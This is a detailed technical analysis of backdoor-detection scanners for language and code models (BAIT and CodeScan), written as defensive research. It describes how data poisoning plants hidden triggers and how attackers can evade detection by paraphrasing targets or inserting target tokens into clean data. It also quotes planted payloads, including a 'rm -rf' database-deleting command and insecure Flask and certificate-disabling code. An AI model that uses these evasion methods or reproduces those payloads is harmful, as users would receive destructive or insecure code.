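Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 if one token is certain, about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and higher if many tokens are plausible. Averaging the probabilities across prompts before calculating entropy is essential, because a clean model may give one token a high probability after each prompt, but a different token each time. The average is then spread across many tokens, and its entropy is high. The entropy is low only if the model gives the same token a high probability across prompts.

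In the look-ahead in step 4, BAIT tries adding each of the five most probable tokens to the sequence and records the highest average probability the model assigns to any following token. It keeps the candidate with the largest recorded value, even if another candidate was more probable to begin with.

BAIT gives each completed sequence a Q-Score, the average probability of its tokens given the clean prompts and the tokens before them. The model's score is the highest Q-Score from any starting token, and BAIT flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

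The published algorithm sums the probabilities from the second token onwards but divides by the full sequence length. A 20-token sequence could then score at most 0.95, and the maximum would be lower for shorter sequences. Since Shen and colleagues report scores as high as 0.999, their software presumably also excludes the first token from the length.

The scanner uses the Q-Score in place of the theorem's bound, which it cannot calculate because α, β and ε are unknown. The cut-off of 0.9 does not follow from the theorem. In the LLaMA3-8B example, the bounds for tokens 2 to 10 average only 0.86, so a backdoored model could satisfy the theorem and still go undetected.

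The search takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. For LLaMA2-7B, the first step alone requires 32,000 × 20 = 640,000 next-token predictions. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and requires about five million. For models trained on Alpaca, the average scan took 290 seconds for LLaMA2-7B and 2,395 seconds for Gemma-7B.

### Why the look-ahead is needed

Shen and colleagues illustrate the look-ahead with a LLaMA2-7B model whose attack target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always took the most probable token produced what looks like a job advertisement, beginning "We are looking for". The text's Q-Score was only 0.37, so the scanner missed the backdoor.

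The small number of prompts was part of the problem. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, well above that of any other token. With 20, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on the prompts drawn. An unlucky sample can therefore push the planted token out of first place, though it usually stays near the top.

BAIT resolves the ambiguity by looking one token ahead. The most probable next token was "looking" after "We are", with probability 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", with probability 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and the planted token was the most probable one at every later step. Only the start was difficult, as expected for a target with a common first word.

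The published entropy rule does not quite fit this example. Shen and colleagues give an entropy of 0.65, which falls in the range for a look-ahead. But if no token has a probability above 0.26, the entropy over the whole vocabulary must be at least ln(1/0.26), or about 1.35, and BAIT should have abandoned the sequence. The terms for "are" and "have" alone add up to 0.65. Perhaps the software calculates entropy over only a few leading candidates, or perhaps the example is simplified. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to settle this.

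In a separate comparison, Shen and colleagues ran three versions of the scanner on groups of ten models, half of them attacked. Always taking the most probable token gave a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on Alpaca models and 0.80 on Self-Instruct models. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.00 but took over 50 minutes per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead and when to give up also gave 1.00 on both, and took 9 to 12 minutes per model.

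### Results on text models

The main evaluation covers 153 models. Most of the attacked models contain a composite backdoor, which requires two triggers, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and one in the user's message. The attacker trains the model to respond normally if only one is present. The targets are fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, and the poison rate ranges from 1% to 10%.

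| Models | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 122 | One attacked model missed, one clean model flagged |
| Larger open models, up to 70 billion parameters | 20 | None |
| Open models used to test four other attacks | 8 | None |
| OpenAI models, all attacked | 3 | None |

On the 122 smaller models, BAIT was also faster than the five trigger inversion methods it outperformed, averaging 794 seconds per model compared with their 895 to 1,903. Scans of the larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes.

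The four other attacks included BadEdit, which changes a model's weights directly, and BadAgent, which targets models that operate software. BAIT scored the attacked models between 0.91 and 0.94 and their clean counterparts between 0.23 and 0.57. The gap between the groups is wide, but the attacked models scored only slightly above the cut-off of 0.9, so a somewhat weaker attack of the same kind could have produced a score below it.

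For the OpenAI models, Shen and colleagues used the company's fine-tuning service with 200 training examples per model, 20 of them poisoned. They had no access to the weights, and the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT still recovered two of the three targets exactly:

| Model | Q-Score | Planted target | Recovered target |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 0.992 | Micheal! He is the best! | Micheal's impeachment is the best! |
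| davinci-002 | 0.999 | Click `<malicious_url>` for more information | The same |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.992 | `rm -rf /newsdata.db` | The same |

The target that BAIT recovered from gpt-3.5-turbo is a shell command that deletes a news database, so BAIT can recover code, at least when the attacker has used exactly the same code in every poisoned example. A high Q-Score doesn't confirm that the attacker planted the recovered text, because the score measures only how consistently the model produces a sequence. For babbage-002, BAIT recovered the wrong sentence with a Q-Score of 0.992. Three clean models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned through the same service scored well below the cut-off.

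BAIT appears fairly insensitive to its settings. In 50 trials with randomly chosen settings on attacked models, its score exceeded the cut-off 47 times. But the trials included no clean models, so they don't measure false alarms. They also varied the upper entropy limit only between 2 and 5, which excludes the default of 1.0.

Shen and colleagues have published their software together with 91 attacked and clean models, which allows others to repeat much of the evaluation.

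### The TrojAI competition

BAIT also did well in the TrojAI competition, whose organisers kept the test models secret. It achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in round 19, which was about language models. The test set consisted of 12 LLaMA2-7B models, half of them poisoned, according to *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the official description of the round by NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests. Each scanner had 30 minutes of computing time per model.

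The round had two versions. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the competition's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), BAIT's developers write that their scanner, built for the first version, scored 1.00 on the second at the first attempt, without tuning. That counts against the suspicion that they had fitted it to one set of models. A team from the research institute SRI International also scored 1.00 and did slightly better on cross-entropy, a measure that penalises confident mistakes (0.28 against 0.32, where lower is better). By July 2024, four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC.

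The organisers concluded that the backdoors had been too easy to find. Each trigger and each response was a fixed phrase. During the round, the organisers noticed that a poisoned model would often complete a trigger or response once it had produced the first token. Given "mercury", for instance, one model would always add "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase appeared so often in its fine-tuning data. BAIT exploits the same effect, but it does not look for triggers, which the effect also exposed in this round.

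To make the task harder, the organisers kept the triggers fixed but had them change the meaning of the response instead of producing a fixed one. In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. The models generated advertisements that were not in their training data. This kind of attack has a recognisable purpose but no single token sequence for a scanner to recover.

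Reese and colleagues also examined weaker backdoors. They selected 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time and tested the best scanner from each of the four teams that had earned a perfect score. Performance now varied widely and was at worst little better than guessing. They do not name the teams, so it is unclear how BAIT fared. A drop in BAIT's performance would be consistent with the theorem, since the bound depends mainly on α. For the last token of a ten-token target, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.78 to 0.47.

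### Training the model to hide the target

An attacker who knows how BAIT works could try to break the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues tested one such attack by inserting four random tokens from the target at random places in clean responses. A haiku about summer, for example, might begin "Click Golden sun descends". The model should then learn that many different tokens can follow "Click" when the trigger is absent. This violates the assumption that the target occurs only in poisoned data.

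They used equal numbers of these altered responses and poisoned examples. The rate in the table applies to each group, so at a rate of 20% the attacker has changed 40% of the training data. Attack success and response quality are both average BLEU scores against the intended text. The quality figure is low even for the clean model because Alpaca is a difficult dataset.

| Rate | Attack success | Response quality | Q-Score |
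|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 8.8% | 0.93 |
| 15% | 82% | 8.2% | 0.92 |
| 20% | 91% | 7.6% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 6.4% | 0.76 |

The attack starts to evade BAIT at a rate of 20%. At that rate, the model has lost about a third of its original quality and produces the target without the trigger in about a tenth of cases, which makes the backdoor easier to notice. Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade BAIT but sacrifices model quality and stealth to do so.

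The harm to the model's writing may come partly from the crude method, which puts random words in the middle of haikus. An attacker could instead write fluent responses that start with the first words of the target and then continue normally. These would weaken the same links, probably with less harm to the model, but Shen and colleagues did not test them. The person running the scan could respond by lowering the Q-Score cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught every attack in the table that worked more than 80% of the time, since the lowest Q-Score among them was 0.76, far above the clean model's 0.35. However, it would also cause more false alarms in models that repeat themselves for innocent reasons.

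### Varying the wording of the target

Another way to weaken the links is to use several versions of the target. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase "Micheal! He is the best!" and trained four LLaMA2-7B models on 10 or 20 versions. They counted the attack as successful if the response contained both the name and a compliment.

| Poison rate | Versions | Attack success | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
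| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.94 |

BAIT flagged both models with the higher poison rate and missed both with the lower one. Shen and colleagues play down the misses because the attack itself worked only about half the time. When it failed, the model had usually left out the name. But a backdoor that works half the time can do a lot of harm if many people use the model. For all four models, BAIT recovered a sentence with the right meaning, such as "Micheal is the best!", so a person reading the output might have become suspicious even when the score was too low to flag the model.

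The successes also offer limited reassurance. At a poison rate of 20%, each of 20 versions accounts for about 1% of the training data, the lowest rate used for a single fixed target in the main experiments, so the model had enough examples to memorise every version separately. The versions were also all short sentences built around the same name and the same compliment, so they could not differ much.

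More varied targets would be harder to recover because the search could fail where the versions diverge. If three continuations are equally likely after a certain token, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, and by the published rule BAIT abandons the sequence, even if every later token has a probability of 1. The same sequence could still pass on its Q-Score alone. With ten scored tokens, one with a probability of 1/3 and nine with a probability of 1, the average is 0.93, which is above the cut-off.

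In later tests by other researchers, BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to the length of the prompt, although it correctly passed the clean models. It classified a backdoored Llama-2 chat model in *bi-GRPO* (2025) as harmless. The trigger "SUDO" made that model comply with harmful requests, and its answers varied with the request, so BAIT had no fixed target to find.

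## Why agreement between tokens misleads in source code

BAIT searches for a sequence of tokens that a model repeats whatever the prompt. This works when planted output stays the same and ordinary output varies, but in source code the reverse is often true. Planted code that opens a template file, for example, has to name the file, and a plausible name depends on the surrounding program. Many harmless pieces of code come out the same after almost any prompt. BAIT may therefore stop partway through the planted code, recover it but score it too low, or score harmless code so highly that a clean model looks attacked.

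### Mostly certain tokens, with a few open choices

In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) tested three kinds of language model on unseen Java and English text, and all three predicted the Java tokens better. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports a difference of 3 to 4 bits for simple models that predict a token from the few before it. Each bit is a factor of two, so by this measure Java is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

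Strict grammar only partly explains why code is more repetitive than English. Casalnuovo and colleagues removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the Java, and words such as articles and conjunctions from the English, to leave mainly the parts that authors choose freely. The remaining Java was still more repetitive than the remaining English. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* reports that removing such tokens widens the gap to between 4 and 8 bits. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that programmers stick to familiar forms because code is hard to read and write. They found similar repetition in legal and technical English and in the writing of language learners, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

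Some parts of code are less predictable than others, however. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites findings that the names of variables and functions account for most of the uncertainty in code, while syntax tokens make it look more predictable than it is. This is compatible with the gap between Java and English widening when such tokens are removed, because removing brackets and keywords makes Java harder to predict, but removing small connecting words from English increases the difficulty even more.

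Code written by language models has the same uneven pattern. *EARL* (2025) examined generated code that describes digital circuits. Over 80% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.15, meaning the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.86, while a small minority had an entropy above 0.6. *AdaDec* (2025) fed correct programs to several models one token at a time and measured the entropy of each prediction. The entropy exceeded 1.2 at about 13% of the steps for one small model and fewer than 10% for the others.

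*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code by human programmers with code by three language models, using cross-entropy, where a lower value means more predictable code. In Python, ChatGPT's code was slightly less predictable than the human code (5.26 against 5.06). But when placeholders replaced the names, the human code was the least predictable in every language tested. The models therefore wrote code with a more regular structure than people did, even where their choice of names made it look more varied. This combination is a problem for a scanner that compares exact tokens.

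### Giving up on the planted code

In the running example, an attacker has trained a model to write insecure Flask code. The scanner appends the correct first token, `with`, to its 20 clean prompts, and the model continues with `open("` and then a file name. In an illustration by Yan and colleagues, that name is `unsubscribe.html` after one prompt, `index.html` after another and `order.html` after a third. The rest of the insecure code is the same each time.

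Three equally likely names give an entropy of about 1.10, which is already above BAIT's limit of 1.0. If each of the 20 prompts required a different name, the entropy would be ln 20, or about 3.0. The entropy can exceed the limit even when one name is clearly favoured. If that name has an average probability of 0.7 and ten others have 0.03 each, the entropy is 1.30. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.02 instead, it is 0.96, just low enough for BAIT to look one step ahead and continue.

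The model may give `order.html` a probability near 1 in a program about orders, and `index.html` a probability near 1 in one about a home page. These predictions conflict only when BAIT averages them over the prompts. BAIT can't skip this step because it needs the average to tell planted text from ordinary text.

One token with several plausible values is enough to end the search. As a rough estimate, if each step independently had a 10% chance of exceeding the entropy limit, a 20-token sequence with 19 predicted tokens would stay within the limit about 14% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and *AdaDec* reports figures for one prompt at a time. Averaging over prompts tends to increase the entropy, so planted code with freely chosen names could stay within the limit even less often.

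Raising the limit would let BAIT continue past the file name. It would choose one name, append it to all 20 prompts and probably find the following tokens easy to predict again. But the limit also keeps the scan practical, because it lets BAIT discard most starting tokens after a few steps. A limit above 3.0, which the case of 20 different names would require, would discard far fewer and let more harmless sequences reach the final scoring.

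Another option is to choose prompts that all call for the same file. This would make the planted code more consistent, but harmless completions would agree more often too.

### Recovering the planted code with a low score

Yan and colleagues describe BAIT as working in two stages. A short warm-up discards starting tokens whose continuations are too uncertain, and a full inversion then extends the remaining ones and calculates their Q-Scores. Varying names near the beginning of the planted code can therefore end the search during the warm-up. If the names come later, BAIT may recover the code and still not flag the model, because the variation can lower the Q-Score.

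The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. For simplicity, they cover only the tokens that the model predicts, not the first token, which the scanner supplies.

| Recovered sequence | Average probabilities | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted code with three free tokens | 17 tokens at 0.98, 3 at 0.2 | 0.863 |
| The same code and five harmless tokens after it | 17 at 0.98, 3 at 0.2, 5 at 0.3 | 0.750 |
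| A list of the months | 20 tokens at 0.97 | 0.970 |

The planted code alone would pass the cut-off of 0.85 that Yan and colleagues used, but not the original 0.9. It would fail both if the harmless tokens after it were included, whereas the list of months would pass both.

The example assumes that the full inversion continues past uncertain tokens. Under the published rule, BAIT would abandon the planted code instead of giving it a low score, because a distribution whose most probable token has a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of at least ln 5, or about 1.61. The scan would miss the code either way.

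Harmless code after the target is a bigger problem in a code model than in a chatbot. In the chatbot attacks that Shen and colleagues studied, the planted sentence is the whole response, so the model normally produces its end-of-response marker next. BAIT stops at this marker to avoid scoring unrelated text. A planted line of code usually sits in the middle of a file, so the model is likely to keep generating code after it. The 60-token limit that Yan and colleagues used for code also leaves more room for unrelated lines after a short target.

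Their results include an example for each flaw in which BAIT recovered the complete target and scored it well below 0.85:

| Flaw and model | What follows the planted code | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|
| V1, Qwen2.5-Coder | A secure call to `render_template()` that can never run | 0.731 |
| V2, CodeLlama | A check for a failed request, with an error message | 0.719 |
| V3, CodeLlama | A status message and a loop | 0.721 |

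Each of these sequences contains the planted code, and a security reviewer who read them could find the flaw. The low scores therefore come from the way BAIT summarises each sequence.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) describes a similar problem in a different task, estimating how uncertain a model is about a program it has written. A few decisive tokens carry most of the useful information, and averaging over the whole program dilutes it. The paper's remedy is to average only the highest token entropies.

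Changing the weights of tokens can reduce one kind of error, but it would not help a scanner identify which tokens belong to an attack. If BAIT scored a sequence by its three least certain tokens, the planted code in the invented example would drop to 0.2, while the list of months would stay at 0.97. If BAIT ignored the least certain tokens instead, the planted code would rise to 0.98, but so would a lot of ordinary code, where most tokens are easy to predict.

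Long targets with fixed wording were easier to detect. Almost all correctly recovered targets with high Q-Scores came from the version of CodeBreaker that disguises code from GPT-4. That version's targets are much longer than those of the other attacks. In one CodeLlama model, for example, the code that decodes `RmFsc2U=` to disable certificate checks scored 0.907. In another, code that decodes `MC4wLjAuMA==` to the address 0.0.0.0, which stands for all network interfaces, scored 0.930.

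Yan and colleagues attribute this to stronger memorisation of long targets. Averaging may also explain part of it. Suppose that target tokens have an average probability of 0.95 and the harmless tokens after them 0.6. In a 60-token sequence, a 50-token target would give a Q-Score of 0.89 and a 20-token target only 0.72, even if the model had memorised both equally well. Disguising insecure code can therefore make it easier for BAIT to find, because the disguise makes the target longer.

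### Mistaking harmless code for an attack

Yan and colleagues give the example of a list of months. After the token `month`, a code model may well write an equals sign and a list that begins with January, February and March. The surrounding program has little influence on what comes next, since the months always have the same names and order. BAIT therefore finds the same tokens after every prompt and assigns a high score, even though nobody planted a backdoor.

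The same can happen when the scan starts from the correct token. In a Qwen2.5-Coder model with a backdoor for V2, the planted code begins with `flag`, but BAIT recovered a variable called `flag_headers`, containing the long string that Chrome uses to identify itself to websites. Programs that download web pages often include such a string, and its wording hardly varies. The recovered code scored 0.899, far higher than the three complete targets in the table above. An alarm on this model would have been correct, but the recovered code would have misled an investigator.

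These errors do not contradict the theorem behind BAIT, which gives a reason to expect that a backdoored model's target tokens will be predictable. BAIT relies on the converse, that a highly predictable sequence indicates a backdoor. Shen and colleagues present this as a presumption and support it with experiments on text models, in which clean models rarely repeated a long sequence after unrelated prompts. Code models, however, have learned many such sequences from ordinary programs.

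BAIT's scoring makes the problem worse. It gives a model the highest Q-Score from any starting token, so one harmless list is enough for a false alarm. If only one starting token in 10,000 led to such a list, a full scan of a 32,000-token vocabulary would find about three on average, with about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Using more clean prompts would not solve this. Extra prompts improve the estimate of each average probability, which helped with the text model whose target began "We have kidnapped you". But the high probability of the month names is not a sampling error, so BAIT would only measure it more accurately with 2,000 prompts instead of 20.

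### Common first tokens weaken the theoretical bound

The theorem's lower bound depends on p₀, the chance that a clean response begins with the target's first token. The value of 0.0000013 in the LLaMA3-8B example may be reasonable for a rare word, but it is far too low for tokens such as `with` or `return`, which start many lines of ordinary Python.

The table gives the bound for higher values of p₀. As in the original example, the poison rate ε is 1%, the backdoor strength α is 0.8 and the target has ten tokens.

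| p₀ | Bound for the second token | Bound for the tenth token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000013 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The bound roughly halves when p₀ reaches the poison rate, because an example that starts with the token is then about as likely to be clean as poisoned. The poison rate also affects the bound much more than it does when the first token is rare. If p₀ is 0.01, increasing the poison rate from 1% to 5% raises the bound for the second token from 0.46 to 0.78.

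With a weaker bound, the scan is no longer guaranteed to work, but it may still work because the true probability can be much higher than the bound, especially for later tokens. A lot of clean code starts with `with open(`, but very little of it then passes the file's contents to `jinja2.Template`. After a sequence that unusual, the model may assign high probability to the rest of the planted code.

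The theorem also assumes that all the tokens of a target are about equally predictable, which fits code poorly. *EARL* found that a large majority of tokens are nearly certain and a small group are uncertain. Suppose that a ten-token target contains one free name with five equally likely values and that every other token is certain. Any exact version of the target then has a probability of 0.2, so α is 0.2. The formula spreads the uncertainty about the name over the whole target, so even with the original, tiny p₀, it gives a bound of only 0.17 for the last token, although the model predicts that token with certainty.

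### Giving BAIT the correct first token

A full scan can fail because it runs out of time or stops at a harmless sequence before it reaches the correct first token. To rule out both causes, Yan and colleagues gave BAIT that token for each of their 84 attacked models with about 7 billion parameters. They counted a recovery as correct if it contained the whole planted target. Before comparing, they removed irrelevant comments and redundant statements and standardised variable names and constants, so a different file name alone did not make a recovery incorrect.

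| Flaw | No complete sequence | Wrong sequence | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 15 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| V2 | 9 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| V3 | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Total | 24 of 84 | 24 of 84 | 36 of 84 |

BAIT recovered 43% of the targets. The models had evidently learned the planted code, because CodeScan recovered 82 of the 84 from the same first tokens. BAIT is unlikely to do much better in a full scan of these models, although a different starting token might occasionally lead into the planted code.

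In the 24 cases without a complete sequence, BAIT stopped during the warm-up. The distribution of these cases across the flaws partly fits the explanation about free names. V1 has the most, and its simplest target reaches a file name almost immediately. V3 has none, and in the published examples its targets start by assigning a fixed address to a variable. But the counts combine several attacks and three base models, so they cannot show how many of the early stops were due to names.

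Yan and colleagues compared the wrong sequences for each flaw with the planted code using BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. Scores averaged 0.17 for V1 and 0.27 for V2, so BAIT had usually recovered code quite different from the target. In one V1 model, it started from `alias`, the first token of a disguised target, and produced a normal, secure call to `render_template()`.

For V3 the average was 0.76, which suggests near misses. This was mainly because the model wrote the first line of the planted code correctly and then commented out the following lines, so Python ignores them. Yan and colleagues suspect the model treats network code as sensitive and comments it out to reduce the risk, but they did not test this.

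Correct recoveries generally had higher Q-Scores than wrong ones, but many wrong sequences scored above 0.85 and a significant share of the correct ones scored below it. A lower cut-off would accept more of the complete targets that scored near 0.72, but it would also accept wrong sequences such as the secure `alias` code, which scored 0.782.

Yan and colleagues used 0.9 as the score at which BAIT could stop a full scan early. Every sequence above that score in this test was correct, but the test included only the correct first tokens, so a list of months could not appear. A full scan tries thousands of other tokens, and some of them led to harmless code that scored higher than the planted code. In the full scans, BAIT flagged 70% of the clean models on average.

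### How far the problem is peculiar to code

BAIT also misses attacks on text models. Shen and colleagues say they focus on attacks with a universal target, meaning one response that stays the same across prompts, and their own test with paraphrased sentences produced two misses. *bi-GRPO* and *MetaBackdoor* report that BAIT failed in 2025 and 2026 tests with variable outputs or unusual triggers. In code, however, even a simple attack varies the target somewhat, because a plausible insecure completion has to use the file names and variables of the surrounding program.

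False alarms seem more closely tied to code. BAIT wrongly flagged only one clean model among the 122 smaller text models in its main evaluation. English has fixed phrases too, but most are short, so the writer can soon choose words freely again. In code, a list of months or a browser identification string can fill most of the sequence that BAIT scores.

Code and English differ only in degree. Casalnuovo and colleagues found code-like repetition in legal and technical English, so a text model that specialises in contracts might also cause more false alarms than the general chatbots BAIT was designed for. The risk may also vary between programming languages. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that Haskell resembles English somewhat more than the other languages do, but Yan and colleagues ran all their experiments on Python.

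## Grouping generations by code structure

Yan and colleagues, from the University of Connecticut and Visa Research, presented CodeScan at the security conference ACM CCS in November 2026. Like BAIT, CodeScan tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of an attack target, but it compares the structure of whole pieces of generated code rather than the probabilities of single tokens. It collects code whose structure recurs after different prompts, then uses a language model as a vulnerability analyser to judge whether the code contains the flaw in question.

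CodeScan appends each token to 20 clean prompts and lets the model write up to 60 tokens after each one. The model samples at a temperature of 1.0, so it picks each new token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. CodeScan lets each prompt lead to its own file name and looks for agreement afterwards, whereas BAIT makes all the prompts share one.

### Reducing a line to its structure

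CodeScan removes comments and blank lines from each generation and splits the rest into lines. It then parses each line into an abstract syntax tree (AST). The internal nodes of such a tree represent constructs such as loops, expressions and declarations, and the leaves represent variables and types, according to *Code vs Serialized AST Inputs for LLM-Based Code Summarization* (2026). In Python, the opening line of the planted Flask code belongs to a tree like this:

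```
With
├── withitem
│   ├── Call
│   │   ├── Name: open
│   │   └── Constant: "index.html"
│   └── Name: f
└── body: the indented lines that follow
```

Spaces and brackets are gone, but the file name and the variable `f` remain. Normalisation replaces variable names, constant values and arguments with the placeholders VAR, VAL and ARG, so `with open("index.html") as f:` and `with open("order.html") as page:` end up with the same structure.

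Replacing names and values with placeholders would not alone hide an extra argument in a call. According to the documentation for Python's *ast* module, each keyword argument has its own node in the tree, so `requests.get(url)` and `requests.get(url, verify=flag)` have different shapes. CodeScan can still put these two calls in the same group. This prevents a harmless option, such as a time limit, from splitting a group, but it also hides the argument that makes the second call unsafe, so a later step has to restore that argument.

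Removing comments probably helps with V3, where BAIT often recovered the first planted line followed by commented-out versions of the rest. CodeScan ignores the commented lines, so generations that contain the working planted code can still form their own group.

### Deciding which groups to follow

At the start, all 20 generations are in one pool. CodeScan sorts them into clusters according to the structure of their first line, decides which clusters to keep, and repeats the process with the second line of the generations that remain. If the clusters have sizes s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_K, the decision rule is as follows:

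1. If s₁ is greater than 5 and at least twice s₂, keep only the largest cluster.
2. Otherwise, calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the pool in cluster i. If H exceeds 0.85 × log₂ K, stop following this pool and save the lines before the current one.
3. Otherwise, follow the two largest clusters as separate pools.

The quantity log₂ K is the highest entropy that K clusters can have, which occurs when they are all the same size. With five clusters it is 2.32, so the limit is 1.97. Here are three ways in which 20 generations might divide:

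| Cluster sizes | Largest ÷ second | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4.7 | Not needed | Keep the cluster of 14 |
| 8, 6, 3, 2, 1 | 1.3 | 2.01 | Stop |
| 9, 7, 2, 1, 1 | 1.3 | 1.81 | Follow the clusters of 9 and 7 |

CodeScan saves the lines it has matched when it stops following a pool or when the pool reaches the end of its generations. Yan and colleagues limit the search to two active pools at a time and three saved candidates in total. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to work out how to enforce this limit and what to do when all the generations agree, leaving no second cluster to compare with the first, because the pseudocode doesn't show either.

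The rule is satisfied when only six of 20 generations agree, if the other 14 all differ from one another. BAIT would reject a comparable token, with an average probability of 0.3 against 14 alternatives at 0.05 each, because the entropy would be 2.46 and its limit is 1.0. CodeScan's better recovery of planted code may therefore come from its more tolerant rule as well as from its use of structure.

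Chance also plays a part, because CodeScan draws only one sample per prompt. Suppose the model writes the planted line after each prompt with the same probability, independently of the others, and no other structure is common. The chance of getting at least six matching lines is then:

| Probability of the planted line | Chance of six or more in 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 30% | 58% |
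| 20% | 20% |

A target the model writes half the time will almost always pass the first line, but one it writes a fifth of the time usually won't.

The entropy limit makes CodeScan stop when the generations split almost evenly between two clusters. If 11 generations share one structure and nine share another, the entropy is 0.99, above the limit of 0.85. Oddly, CodeScan would follow both leading clusters in the third example above, even though they are smaller and four other generations match neither. With only two clusters, the entropy falls below the limit only if the larger is at least 2.6 times the size of the smaller, in which case step 1 has normally already selected it. By the published rule, CodeScan could therefore lose a planted line that appears in half the generations if all the others contain the same harmless alternative.

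### The rule applied to the Flask example

Suppose the scan has reached the token `with` in a model trained to write the insecure Flask code. The cluster sizes below are invented, but the code follows an illustration by Yan and colleagues.

| Line | What the generations contain | Cluster sizes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly `with open(…) as f:` | 17, 2, 1 | Keep 17 |
| 2 | Mostly `return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()` | 16, 1 | Keep 16 |
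| 3 | A decorator for the next page, a new function, the program's main block or something else | 6, 5, 3, 2 | Stop |

On the third line, the largest cluster is only 1.2 times the size of the second largest, and the entropy of 1.88 exceeds the limit of 1.70. CodeScan therefore saves the first two lines, which are exactly the planted code.

The file names, which could have ended BAIT's search at the first line, did not affect CodeScan. The unrelated code after the target did not affect it either, because CodeScan cut that code off where the generations diverged.

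Grouping by structure still picks up harmless repetition. A list of months has the same structure every time, just as it has the same tokens. Normalisation creates more harmless matches, because any two lines that assign a constant to a variable now look identical. CodeScan can tolerate these matches because it treats recurring code as evidence of an attack only after the vulnerability analyser has examined it.

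### Restoring the arguments

The analyser needs real code, and a cluster may contain up to 20 versions. Picking one at random could give the wrong answer. In the V2 attack, `requests.get(url, verify=flag_enc)` disables the certificate check if `flag_enc` is `False`, but a generation that omits the `verify` argument is safe and can belong to the same cluster.

CodeScan therefore builds a representative version by majority vote, in a step called target extraction. It parses each generation in the cluster into function calls, argument positions, keyword arguments and expressions. For each of these roles, it sorts the cluster's expressions by type, such as variable or constant, and counts a missing expression as its own type. It then combines the most common option for each role.

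If nine of 14 generations set `verify` to a variable, two set it to a constant and three leave it out, the reconstructed call uses the variable because it is the most common choice. The call is therefore unsafe, which is the intended result. The method relies on safe versions being in the minority, which Yan and colleagues say is typical.

CodeScan's vote could fail if unsafe code comes in several forms. Suppose five generations contain `verify=flag_enc`, four contain `verify=False` and six have no such argument. Nine of the 15 calls are unsafe, but variables and constants count separately, so "missing" gets the most votes and the reconstructed call would be safe. CodeScan also votes on each role separately, so it can assemble a call that none of the generations contained.

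Function names also matter. In another test, Yan and colleagues planted a flaw that makes the model's code read a data file with `yaml.load(…, Loader=yaml.Loader)` instead of `yaml.safe_load(…)`. Once placeholders replace the names and arguments, the two calls have the same structure. CodeScan still recovered the planted call exactly in all three models tested, so either its normalisation keeps library function names or the vote restored them.

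### Lines that are not complete statements

Parsing code line by line is difficult in practice because many lines of Python are not valid by themselves. A `with` header, for example, needs an indented block after it. A test in the source code of Python (2022) checks for an error when an `except` header has no such block, and the same rule applies to `with`. A standard parser would therefore reject the first line of the planted Flask code on its own.

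Yan and colleagues put each line that fails to parse in its own bucket. If this happened to all 20 `with` headers, the entropy would be at its maximum and the search would stop at the first line with nothing to save. But CodeScan did recover targets that begin with this line, so it must treat headers differently. It could add a dummy body such as `pass` before parsing, or use an error-tolerant parser such as Parso, which the documentation for Python's `ast` module recommends.

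The second line of the Flask code is easier. Python can't run a `return` statement outside a function, but it can still parse one once the program has removed the indentation. Without indentation, though, a line inside a block looks the same as one after it.

The two planted targets that CodeScan failed to recover when it started from the correct first token suggest that it does discard other invalid lines. Both were in V1 models with a TrojanPuzzle backdoor, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder and the other on StarCoder2. A model with this backdoor is meant to copy `render` from the trigger. Clean prompts contain no trigger, so these two models left the word out and wrote `jinja2.Template(f.read()).()`, which is not valid Python. The recovered code had an average BLEU score of only 0.22 against the planted code. The score should have been much higher if CodeScan had kept the invalid line, which lacks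 only one word, so it probably stopped before that line and saved only the header. Four other models with a TrojanPuzzle backdoor wrote `render` correctly without the trigger.

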